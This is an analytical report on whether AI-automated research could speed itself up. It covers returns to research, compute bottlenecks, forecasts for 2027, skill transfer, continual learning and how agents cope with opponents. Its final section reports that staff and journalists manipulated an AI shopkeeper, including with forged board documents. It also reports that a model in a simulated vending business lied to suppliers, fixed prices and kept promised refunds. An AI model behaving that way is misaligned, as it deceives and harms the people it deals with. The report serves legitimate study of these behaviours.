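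On METR's main estimate, Anthropic would progress at roughly half its present speed without AI. To reach Cotra's parity threshold, agents working without any people would have to sustain more than half the present pace, which is about as fast as the company progressed with its human staff before October 2025. Neither METR's findings nor the shadow evaluations suggest that agents can do this yet. The adequacy threshold is much easier to reach and may not require good judgement, because agents that never asked an original question would still make progress if they kept making the training code a little faster each month.

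## Could AI research keep accelerating without more chips?

Small improvements to software matter far more if each one makes the next easier to find. In a software intelligence explosion, AI speeds up its own progress by improving AI software, without additional chips. Chip factories take years to build, so an acceleration within months would have to run on roughly the hardware companies already owned.

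### The feedback loop

In this debate, better software means that a company needs less computing power to train a model of a given ability. In February 2026 Epoch AI guessed that the computing power needed falls about tenfold each year, but thought that anything from twofold to fiftyfold was plausible. If AI could do all the research behind these gains, the loop would work like this:

1. AI researchers find better software.
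2. The better software lets the same chips support more AI researchers, or cleverer ones.
3. These researchers find the next improvement sooner, unless it is too much harder to find than the last.

The third step may fail because researchers usually find the easy improvements first. Whether it fails depends on the returns to software research, *r*, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Cumulative effort is all the work done on the problem so far.

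Suppose the number of AI researchers grows in proportion to software efficiency, and they have just spent a year doubling the total research effort to date. The next doubling takes twice as much work. If *r* is 2, efficiency has quadrupled, so four times as many researchers do that work in six months. If *r* is 1, twice as many researchers need another year. If *r* is 0.5, only 1.4 times as many researchers are available, and they need 17 months. Each doubling takes 2<sup>1−*r*</sup> times as long as the one before, so progress speeds up when *r* is above 1 and slows when it is below.

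If *r* is 2, the first doubling takes a year, the next six months, the next three months and so on, so the software would become infinitely good within two years, which nobody expects. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that each round of improvement takes time, for instance because a company has to train a new model before the model can do research. If that time cannot shrink towards zero, growth may still be faster than exponential, but it cannot reach infinity by any particular date.

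A simple way to estimate *r* is to divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) assumes that both have tripled every year, which makes *r* exactly 1. If efficiency has instead grown tenfold a year, as Epoch AI guesses, *r* is ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1. Uncertainty about past efficiency growth is therefore enough to change the result from a borderline case to an explosion.

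### Three years of progress in one

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) describes a simulation of what would happen after a company replaced each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AIs that think 30 times as fast. It has three main inputs:

- **The initial jump.** Software progress becomes 2 to 32 times as fast as it was from 2020 to 2024, with a median of 8.
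- **Returns to research.** *r* starts between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2.
- **Room for improvement.** Software can become between a million and 10<sup>16</sup> times as efficient before it reaches its limits.

The simulation gives about a 60% chance of more than three years of AI progress in one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten. The chances of the same progress in four months are about 40% and 10%. A year of progress here means the combined gains from better software and additional chips in a recent year. Forethought assumes that software supplied half of those gains, so with chips fixed, three years of progress requires six years' worth of software improvements. For comparison, GPT-2, which could just about write a coherent paragraph, came out three years before ChatGPT.

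Much of this rests on guesswork. One source for the initial jump is a survey of five researchers, whose estimates of the overall speed-up ranged from 2 to 20 times. Forethought has little confidence in the exact numbers. The results apply only if AI can do the whole job of a research staff, which the agents of summer 2026 could not do, and if nobody pauses to check whether the new systems are safe.

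### The objection from computing power

The simulation also makes a generous assumption about experiments. A promising training method may fail in practice, and researchers usually have to train a model to find out. A company that suddenly had a million AI researchers would still have the same number of chips for experiments.

Economists can express this objection with a production function:

*Y* = [*aK*<sup>*ρ*</sup> + (1 − *a*)*L*<sup>*ρ*</sup>]<sup>1/*ρ*</sup>

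*Y* is the pace of software progress, *K* is the computing power available for experiments, *L* is research labour, and *a* is the weight given to computing power. The exponent *ρ* equals (*σ* − 1)/*σ*, where *σ* is the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power.

Let *a* be 0.5, and count the present values of *K*, *L* and *Y* as 1. If *σ* is 0.5, then *ρ* is −1, and with *K* fixed the formula becomes

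*Y* = 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/*L*)

This is Amdahl's law, with experiments as the part that never gets faster. Ten times the labour makes progress 1.8 times as fast, and unlimited labour at most doubles its speed. If *ρ* is −0.2, the labour term still shrinks to zero as *L* grows, but the ceiling is 0.5<sup>−5</sup>, or 32 times the original speed. The table shows how much the result depends on *σ*.

| *σ* | *ρ* | Pace with 10 times the labour | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
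|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| About 0.7 | −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | About 6 |
| About 0.83 | −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 0 | 3.2 | 32 | None |

Forethought's simulation uses the last row. According to Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), studies of other parts of the economy suggest values of *ρ* between −1.2 and −0.15, which imply ceilings between about 2 and 100. Researchers at Epoch AI who raised the objection cited an estimate of 0.7 for *σ* from American manufacturing.

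Even with a ceiling of 6, AI could advance about three times as fast as before without new chips, if software supplies half of all progress. But the pace would drop again, because near the ceiling extra researchers add almost nothing while improvements keep getting harder to find.

Forethought gives several reasons to think that AI research is less constrained than a factory. The factory studies measured what happens when the ratio of workers to machines changes by a factor of about two, but an intelligence explosion would change it by a factor of many thousands. The studies also varied the number of workers, not how smart or fast they were. Finally, researchers need chips to run experiments, and when software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability.

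A sceptic can answer that only experiments nearly as large as the biggest training runs matter, and that better software does not make more of them possible. Forethought replies that the number of such experiments the world could run has fallen over the past ten years, because training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, yet software progress did not slow. It concludes that *ρ* is probably between −0.2 and 0, in which case limited computing power would hardly slow an explosion at first but might well stop it later.

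### Two estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure *σ* in AI companies themselves. They assembled 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, when computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If companies respond by buying so much computing power that wages become a smaller share of their spending, they are using it in place of people, and *σ* is above 1.

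Measured this way, *σ* is 2.58. But Whitfill and Wu also tried counting how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of the largest models. Models grew so quickly that the price of each experiment rose faster than wages. Wages still became a smaller share of spending, so companies were not replacing the expensive experiments with people. This version gives a *σ* of −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

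In Whitfill and Wu's model, an explosion is possible if *σ* is above 1, as long as ideas do not become harder to find too quickly. If *σ* is below 1, an explosion is possible only if human researchers could have set one off without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

The data don't show which estimate is right, mainly because companies do not publish how much computing power they use for experiments. Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company in every year used a third as much for research as for training, a ratio taken from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of large experiments never changed, and they admit that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later figure, that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 and final training runs only 10%. The first estimate has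 a different problem, which is that accounting for the size of companies' training runs completely changed the answer. That should not have happened if the estimate described the companies correctly.

### Gains that depend on scale

A shortage of chips may also slow software progress by limiting the size of the final training run. Epoch AI argues that some of the most important software improvements save more computing power in larger runs. Its main evidence compares modern transformers with the LSTM, an older design for language models. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a training run of 10<sup>15</sup> calculations and 26 times as efficient in one of 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>. If the trend continued to 10<sup>23</sup>, it would be more than 20,000 times as efficient.

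Some of what looked like steady invention may therefore have been companies applying a few good ideas on ever larger computers. If training runs stopped growing, these gains would stop too, however many AI researchers were working. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case with the formula *C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *C* is capability, *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is the computing power used for training. Once *A* exceeds *T*, better algorithms alone don't increase capability.

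This also weakens Forethought's point about the past ten years. Software progress may have looked steady because training runs were growing, rather than because researchers could manage with fewer large experiments.

But the evidence for scale dependence is weak. The experiments stopped at 10<sup>18</sup> calculations, so the figure for 10<sup>23</sup> extends the trend by a factor of 100,000. Better training data could also explain much of the progress. Epoch AI noted that models had improved over the previous year with little growth in training computing power. AI researchers might be able to produce better data without larger training runs.

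Epoch AI and Forethought differ much less in their predictions than in their arguments. Epoch AI leans against an explosion, but gives about a 15% chance that automated research would make software 100,000 times as efficient within a year. Forethought takes the possibility much more seriously and gives a gain of that size a 10% to 40% chance.

### How strong is the loop now?

Cunningham and colleagues ask what would make the acceleration sustain itself, even if people still did part of the research. Their condition is that the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

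- *r*, which they set at 1;
- the percentage by which research effort rises when AI capability rises by 1%;
- the percentage by which capability rises when software efficiency rises by 1%, which they put at 6.5.

The measure of capability is an index that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. On that scale, the middle number has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point must make research about 15% more productive. One point is the difference between the scores of Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

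It also scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff have reported a fourfold gain in productivity, which, spread over those 16 points, is about 9% a point and below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they also expect each point to raise productivity by more as AI takes over more of the work.

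Naam is more sceptical and thinks the loop is 5 to 10 times too weak, while the figures of 9% and 15% imply a factor of less than 2. Much of the difference could come from how much one trusts people's reports of their own productivity. If productivity really rose 1.4 times over those 16 points, rather than 4 times, each point was worth about 2% instead of 9%, and the loop would have to be about seven times stronger to reach 15%.

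Naam also argues that real research is harder than benchmarks suggest, and that maintaining the present pace takes exponentially more resources. Companies may therefore need better AI just to avoid slowing down, so AI could contribute a lot to research without progress accelerating. In September he wrote that there was no sign of runaway acceleration. In October METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, which counts against his view but falls short of runaway acceleration. Naam accepts that he may be wrong, because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

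Two of the economists behind the 15% threshold summarised their work in a July note for METR (2026). They listed several reasons why an acceleration might not last, including shortages of data and computing power, but did not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. They could not rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities".

A loop could also pass the threshold and later fall back below it. If a program uses half of a chip's capacity, no researcher can make it more than twice as efficient. Once agents have perfected the parts of training that are easy to check, the remaining parts determine the pace. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) similarly treats research tasks as complements that cannot fully replace one another. In its model, making AI cheaper to run helps less and less unless AI also learns to do the tasks that still require people.

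### The forecast for 2027

In November the AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, sharply shortened its forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean, roughly, AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. Three months earlier, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had reported that their views had hardly changed. At that time even Kokotajlo, who expected a superhuman AI researcher soonest, gave it only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

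They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

Lifland and colleagues base the forecast mainly on METR's assessment of Anthropic, which implies a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI. In August, their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They then used several methods to estimate when the superhuman researcher would arrive.

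| Method | Predicted arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much staff say AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the growth in the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much each index point helps research | July or December 2027 |
| Run the group's full model and keep only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

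The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because they draw heavily on information about one company. When a measured value is very unlikely under a model, the model or the measurement may be wrong. At the low end of METR's range, AI's contribution to the speed-up would be only a factor of about 1.2. Lifland and colleagues also published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors, though they doubted that these would change the main conclusions.

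Their track record is mixed. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on measurable predictions had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. On METR's estimate, though, AI's contribution to research is now five months ahead of the scenario. Small changes to such models can move the predicted date by years. In February Thomas Kwa published a simplified version of the group's model. It predicted that AI would do 99% of AI research in about 2032, according to METR's *Notes*.

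The AI Futures Project does not assume a fixed supply of chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold each year. The project's forecast for 2027 could therefore come true even if an explosion based on software alone is impossible.

### What each side would expect to see

If the feedback loop in AI research is getting stronger, each new model should raise research productivity by more than the last one did. Progress at companies like Anthropic should also keep accelerating during 2027, even if their computing power grows no faster than before, and methods that agents discover in small experiments should keep working in large training runs. If the AI Futures Project is right, by the end of 2027 at least one company should find it easier to do without its human researchers than without its AI.

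If Naam is right, companies will put far more AI labour into research and progress will continue at roughly its usual pace. If experiments are the bottleneck, companies with more chips should pull ahead of those with equally good agents but fewer chips. If software gains depend on scale, progress should slow when training runs stop growing. A burst of progress that ends after a year or so would suggest that agents had improved only the parts of training that a program can check.

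Some evidence supports either answer. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. This suggests the agents have become very valuable to the company. But a chip running an agent cannot run an experiment at the same time, so the growth in AI labour may be leaving less computing power for experiments.

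AI companies could do much to settle the matter. They could give randomly chosen teams more researchers or more computing power and compare the results, although this would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper method: asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both doubled. If doubling the researchers alone would achieve nearly as much as doubling both, a shortage of chips is unlikely to stop the acceleration soon.

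## Would faster AI research supply the abilities that are missing?

Faster research would not necessarily produce AI with broader abilities. A company whose agents improved its models ten times as fast might end up with ones that program extremely well but still cannot run a restaurant or remember what they learned months earlier. Faster research could lead indirectly to dangerous AI only if research agents can produce successors that learn on the job, carry out plans over months, deal with people and operate machines.

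### Why research ability might be enough

People can do all of these things, so there are ways to learn them, and finding those ways is a research problem like any other. Cotra writes on Planned Obsolescence that she expects the AIs that come out of automated research to learn new skills, such as controlling robots, making semiconductors and mining, from orders of magnitude less data than today's systems need. If the AIs could learn these trades quickly, they would not have to know them in advance.

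Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) gives the most detailed defence of this view. It distinguishes a trained model from the algorithm that trained it. A neural network trained on chess is bad at Go, but AlphaZero's learning algorithm mastered both games. Similarly, evolution shaped the human brain for hunting on the savanna, and people use it for string theory. Forethought therefore expects a learning algorithm that agents develop on digital tasks to work on other tasks too. To check this as they went along, the agents could, for example, develop an algorithm on mathematics and programming, test it on a video game and on obscure accounting software, and keep only what worked on all of them.

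The comparison with evolution is weaker than it looks, because the brain's way of learning arose in the physical world and turned out to work on symbols too, whereas research agents would have to start with symbols and find a way of learning that works in the physical world. Patel's example, the transformer, is a better precedent, since researchers now also use it to control robots, though those robots still need a lot of their own training data.

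### Why it might not be

Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, doubt that gains on checkable tasks add up to broad self-improvement. They also expect other obstacles, such as the need for data from real-world experiments, and some may have gone unnoticed because they are not yet limiting progress. For example, it was unclear how much reinforcement learning environments (simulated settings in which a model practises) would matter until they proved useful. Companies then built many of them, so this example suggests that hidden obstacles delay progress, but not that they stop it.

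Tom Reed, a former GovAI researcher, makes the data objection more concrete in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*. Much of the knowledge AI companies and chipmakers need exists only in their employees' heads or depends on studies nobody has run, so an AI could not learn it from existing records, however efficiently it learned. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained their work aloud, Reed thinks that recording enough would take months and that the first attempt to use the recordings would fail. He also suspects that automated researchers will be worst at inventing new paradigms.

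### Does skill at checkable tasks carry over?

Several teams have trained models on one kind of task and tested them on others. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) and *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) used mathematics problems whose answers a program can mark. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained agents in one simulated environment and tested them in four others. The models in the table below had between 4 and 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading ones. Scores are out of 100.

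| Training | Score on the trained task | Scores elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (Yin and colleagues) | 71.6 to 79.8 | Programming, 58.5 to 82.9; open-ended chat, 4.3 to 29.9 |
| Mathematics (Huan and colleagues) | 27.7 to 53.8 | Tasks that need little reasoning, 45.7 to 53.2 |
| Mathematics, by imitating another model's solutions (Huan and colleagues) | 27.7 to 49.8 | The same tasks, 45.7 to 21.1 |
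| Household chores (Xi and colleagues) | 26.6 to 92.0 | Up by 3.1 on average |
| Moving around a simple grid world (Xi and colleagues) | 67.0 to 88.8 | Down by 3.2 on average |

Mathematics training greatly improved programming, although the problems contained almost no code, but it helped less with conversation. When Yin and colleagues instead trained the same model on chat, using a second model that predicts which answers people prefer, the chat score reached 61.2. A model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions reached only 30.3. This is good evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view. It suggests that adding more checkable tasks does not make a model good at what people value in an answer. Even the gain to 29.9 may partly reflect ability the model already had, since nobody had yet trained it to act as an assistant.

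But the chat-trained model also scored 79.2 in mathematics, almost the same as the model trained on mathematics. Companies can therefore train models on tasks that no program can mark, if they have a good enough substitute for human judgement. This matters for handling people, because success there depends mostly on the judgement of the people concerned.

Skill carried over much less between the agents' environments. After training in the grid world, one agent's score in a simulated web shop fell from 28.6 to 10.3. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, also found that scores in unfamiliar environments fell as scores in the training environment rose. Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, prepared a model for a simulated science laboratory better than a more realistic household did, and the study found that realism was not the most important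 factor. Adding irrelevant details to the training environment also improved transfer. Researchers can therefore measure and improve transfer, and agents could run thousands of such experiments.

These studies test what a trained model carries over to new tasks, while Forethought's argument is about learning algorithms, so they don't refute it. They are a bigger problem for an earlier step, in which agents have to become good at open-ended research. Forethought admits that reinforcement learning still seems to generalise only to a limited extent. If that continues, companies may have to build separate training data for most parts of AI research.

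### Learning during use

A language model's weights stay fixed after training, so what it learns while working lasts only as long as the text is in its context, the material it can take into account at once. One solution would be to update the weights during use while avoiding catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning overwrites what the model already knows. Another would be to make learning from context so good that the weights need not change. An essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site sets out the argument for the second solution: models may be only a millionth as efficient as people at learning during training, but a company can train a model once and use it in billions of sessions, so how well it learns within a session is what matters.

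Prominent researchers disagree about how hard continual learning is to achieve. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that in 2025 Patel called the lack of it a "huge huge problem" that would last for years, and that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more optimistic. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* reports that Sutton considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable", though his company depends on curing it.

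Researchers can measure progress entirely inside a computer. One test, which Epoch AI's *CL-bench* describes, has 1,899 tasks based on invented laws, financial products and game rules, so that a model cannot rely on what it learned in training. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, gave AI systems series of related problems, such as 40 questions about a database with cryptic table names. They compared each system with a copy that forgot everything between problems:

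gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

The best system, which kept its whole history in context, had an average gain of 25.4%. With that gain, a system that scored 40 out of 100 without experience would score about 55 with it. Software designed to manage memories did worse, and the most expensive example gained only 8.6%. Agents often stuck with early mistakes even when feedback showed that they were wrong. The newest model tested came out in April 2026. None of the systems changed its weights, so the results measure progress in learning from context but not in the other solution, learning by changing weights.

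### Memory over long projects

A project that lasts for months produces far more material than fits in a model's context. The agent has to decide what to write down, find it when it matters and discard it when it goes out of date, and nobody has found a reliable way to make it do all three. Keeping more of the original text is not enough. In tests with its card game, Epoch AI found that only the Claude Fable models did significantly better when more context could build up before the software condensed it.

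Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, tested whether memory helps agents do AI research. Five agents worked through series of small machine-learning projects, usually with 30 minutes for each. One copy of each agent kept its files and history, while another started every project afresh. A quarter of the way through the allotted time, the experienced copies led by an average of 24 points out of 100. By the deadline their average lead was 1.2 points, and only two of the five were still ahead. Experience helped agents find a good solution sooner but seldom helped them find a better one. The early lead might matter more in projects where each attempt takes a week.

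The *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) is closer to office work. More than 50 professionals wrote its 120 jobs, each with five stages that build on earlier ones. The best system, Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's own agent software, passed 47.7% of the stages and finished 23.3% of the jobs. Letting agents retry a failed stage after feedback produced a median improvement of only 5.3 percentage points, and some of that may come from the second attempt rather than the feedback. The scores somewhat understate the agents' ability, because failing one stage locks all the later ones.

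Such tests run on computers, but people have to write them. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training environments for AI developers, told Transformer that a shortage of human experts severely limits this work. An automated research programme to improve memory would need either those experts or agents that could write good tests themselves.

### Learning from few examples

A teenager needs about 20 hours of practice to learn to drive, many orders of magnitude less than Waymo's cars needed. To close this gap, researchers would have to find a way to train systems with far fewer examples. They can easily measure progress on digital tasks by counting how many examples a system needs to reach a given level of skill.

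Forethought sees four possible routes to the missing abilities: better training algorithms, better learning from context, practice material that AIs generate from a little real data, and a large automated search for an entirely new approach. It is unsure about the first because it is unclear how much more efficiently language models learn from data than they used to. There is better evidence for the second, such as GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC Prize's unfamiliar puzzles.

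However, faster AI research may itself require the ability it is supposed to supply, which is learning from few examples. Today's models understand the transformer because people have written millions of articles, tutorials and programs about it. If an AI invented a replacement, the next model would have only a few AI-written papers to learn from, and might be worse than people at the new kind of research. Forethought calls this a "paradigm tax". It replies that agents can produce their own tutorials and practice problems, though this takes resources, and that it would be surprised if data problems made an intelligence explosion take more than twice as long. That estimate is a judgement, because no AI has yet had to master a major technique that people had not already written about.

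### Physical skill

To control machines, an AI needs a learning method that can handle parts that slip, wear out and break. Agents can do much of this research in simulation, but a simulator contains only what its makers thought to include. Sutton and his co-founder Khurram Javed argue that the world is far more complex than any simulator. The final tests therefore need real machines, which run at the same speed whether a person or an AI designed the experiment.

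Simulation has nevertheless achieved a lot. In 2023 a drone that researchers at the University of Zurich had trained mostly in simulation won most of its races against three human champions on a known course. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed a robot tidying kitchens in homes it had never entered, although its training had included recordings of robots in many other homes. Both tasks are much easier than keeping a chip factory running.

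Self-driving cars are the sceptics' main example. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that their developers relied on repeated practice, as AlphaZero did, but needed decades rather than hours because safety limits how quickly a car can learn from its mistakes. Forethought thinks that a better learning algorithm would need much less practice, and that people could supply the data quickly. If a thousand workers in each occupation wore cameras for four months, they would record more than 300 years of experience per occupation. But video does not show how hard a welder presses, and many companies would refuse to share the recordings. Forethought makes its case without experimental evidence that a method developed on purely digital tasks can master manual work.

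### A slow loop of engineers

Agents might also find the missing ideas without becoming original. An engineer can make progress by applying established methods, trying many variations and keeping what works. Agents that could do this reliably might keep AI research going by themselves, however slowly, which is what Cotra's adequacy threshold requires. Eventually they might come across a better way of learning, which their successors could use to find other ideas faster.

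Human researchers would probably develop the missing abilities before agents working alone could, because they can use the same agents and add the judgement that the agents lack. If a new learning method would take people and agents three years together and agents alone thirty, no company would use scarce chips to run the agents alone. Research by agents alone would matter mainly if people had stopped, for instance because governments had banned the research and somebody left agents running in secret.

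This objection gives little reason to hope that the ability will stay missing, because it means the ability arrives after three years instead of thirty. The human researchers might understand the ability better and could decide not to release it, which would make it easier to control. In *Lossy self-improvement*, published in Interconnects, Lambert argues that self-improvement is real but will not lead to a fast takeoff, which is also a claim about speed.

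### Missing for how long?

Some research takes a long time however clever the researcher is. To find out which medicines slow ageing, for example, an AI might have to wait 60 years while people grow old. No unavoidable wait like this is known to hold back research on learning during use, long-term memory or learning from few examples. Human brains can do all three, so we know they are possible, and researchers can run the experiments and score most of the results on computers. In the dispute over data, both sides broadly expect the necessary discoveries to come. Those who expect slower progress told Transformer that the discoveries could take five years, 20 or longer.

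Even if the agents of 2026 cannot learn on the job, that is therefore no reason to feel safe in 2030. Faster research matters most for lasting loss of control. An AI that could adapt to its opponents and pursue a plan for months would have much of what it needed to keep control, and its developers could give it those abilities using only computers. To cause extinction and survive afterwards, it would also need physical skill, and the pace of that research depends partly on trials with real machines. Mass harm depends least on these discoveries, because the people who misuse an AI can already learn, remember and do physical work.

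## How far do opponents and missing feedback limit digital agents?

An AI that learned quickly and remembered everything could still fail because it couldn't tell whether its plan was working, or because somebody was trying to defeat it. Sceptics tend to call such settings messy or open-ended, but these terms conflate four features that limit agents in different ways.

### Four features of a hard task

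Sometimes success is hard to check. A woman translating a poem can show a friend her draft within minutes and change any line, and nobody is working against her, but no test can show whether her translation is good. In other tasks, feedback is slow. If a forecaster predicts next year's rainfall, she can check her forecast exactly with a rain gauge, and a bad forecast does her no harm, but she has to wait a year.

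Other mistakes can't be undone. A diamond cutter sees at once whether a stone has split cleanly, and no one is working against her, but she can't put the pieces back together. In online chess, the result is always clear and the loser can start a new game immediately. Chess is hard because the opponent looks for the positions that the other player handles worst.

If no program can grade the work, a company can't easily use reinforcement learning to make an agent better at it. Slow feedback gives the agent fewer chances to learn each year. Irreversible mistakes rule out trial and error, which programming agents rely on constantly. An opponent can make an agent's past experience misleading by doing something the agent has never encountered.

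| Task | Is success easy to check? | Wait for feedback | Can the agent undo mistakes? | Opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws in a copy of a program | Yes | Minutes | Yes | None |
| Breaking into a live network | Usually | Minutes to weeks | Not if it sets off an alarm | Security staff, if there are any |
| Running a shop | Yes, by counting the money | Days to weeks | Mostly | Some customers and suppliers |
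| Choosing a research direction | No | Months or years | Mostly, at the cost of time | None |
| Releasing a pathogen | Yes | Weeks | No | Health authorities, afterwards |
| Holding power against governments | No, since a quiet rival may be preparing | Months or years | Rarely | Armies, police and intelligence services |

It is uncertain how much each feature explains the strengths of today's agents. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* uses METR's records to test hypotheses about which properties of a task make agents good at it. It finds little or no support for any of them, though its author mostly blames the data and the method.

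### Judgement in METR's November update

METR's time horizons come from self-contained tasks with clear criteria that a program can apply, so they involve few of these difficulties. The length of tasks that leading models complete had been doubling about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's results with much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. The exponential growth continued on tasks that a program can mark, but models did worse on tasks that required judgement. Models were asked to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the tests useful, Newsroom America reports. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. METR (2026)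 had also included a set of rated conceptual arguments in its September assessment of Claude Opus 5.5. Such a task can only be marked against other people's opinions of the arguments.

Models are also getting better at judgement. METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while models from a year ago were "clearly below the bar". But Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to stay hard to establish, so it may be impossible to say how fast the gap is closing. The shadow evaluations fit this pattern, since agents did all the engineering but still wrote papers that the reviewers rejected.

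The rapid growth in time horizons on checkable tasks seems real. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people take on the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were much less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could make them 2.3 times too long or too short. Equal multiples of the horizon also don't mean equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

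Models seem to handle much shorter tasks in ordinary work inside AI companies than in METR's tests. OpenAI said in November that its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the task lengths at which models succeed 80% of the time. For the same models, estimates based on METR's tests were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also estimated 26.7 hours for the best models of September, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply that the companies' figures were about 12 and 9 minutes.

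Those numbers probably exaggerate the weakness. Some tasks that employees hand over may be impossible, an objection Naam discusses, and even a few impossible tasks make 80% success hard to reach at any task length. Employees may also give agents harder tasks as the agents improve. Anthropic, whose models may be ahead, has published no comparable data. Still, a factor of 33 is too large to dismiss, and it suggests that an 80% success rate on tidy tasks is weak evidence of reliability on other tasks.

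Even in programming, an agent's measured success depends on who checks its work. METR's *Notes* report that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the recent agents' changes that passed the automatic tests. This matters a great deal to a company that has to maintain the code for years, but an attacker who needs a program to break into one server once doesn't care whether it is well written.

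### An AI shopkeeper and its customers

A shop is an easy test of how agents cope with opponents, since most customers are honest and the worst likely outcome is losing money. Anthropic's *Project Vend* put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop lost money, partly because employees talked Claude into selling them tungsten cubes far below cost.

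Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports on the project's second phase, which used newer models and better tools. The AI shopkeeper could now see what it had paid for its stock, and it was instructed to research prices and delivery times before promising anything. Money-losing weeks largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London.

The shopkeeper still had trouble with mischievous customers, though no longer much with honest ones. It was ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead until somebody pointed out that a 1958 American law forbids such contracts. When an employee reported shoplifting, it tried to hire him as a security guard for less than the minimum wage. During a vote on a name for the AI chief executive, it concluded that an employee called Mihir had been elected chief executive.

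Anthropic had added another copy of Claude as chief executive to impose discipline, but the chief executive approved requests for leniency towards customers about eight times as often as it refused them. The two agents had the same blind spots because they were the same model, so copies of an AI may not catch one another's mistakes. Reporters at The Wall Street Journal, whom Anthropic had invited to attack the system, used forged documents from a board meeting to strip the chief executive of its authority.

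Anthropic suspects that training models to be helpful caused many of these failures, because the shopkeeper behaved like a friend who wanted to be nice. If so, a company could remove much of the weakness without making the model more intelligent. Results from early 2026 suggest the same. Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the project, gave Claude Opus 4.6 a simulated vending business and told it to make as much money as it could. The model lied to suppliers, agreed on prices with competitors and kept money it had promised to refund. It gave in much less easily, though it faced nobody in the simulation as inventive as a journalist trying to trick it.

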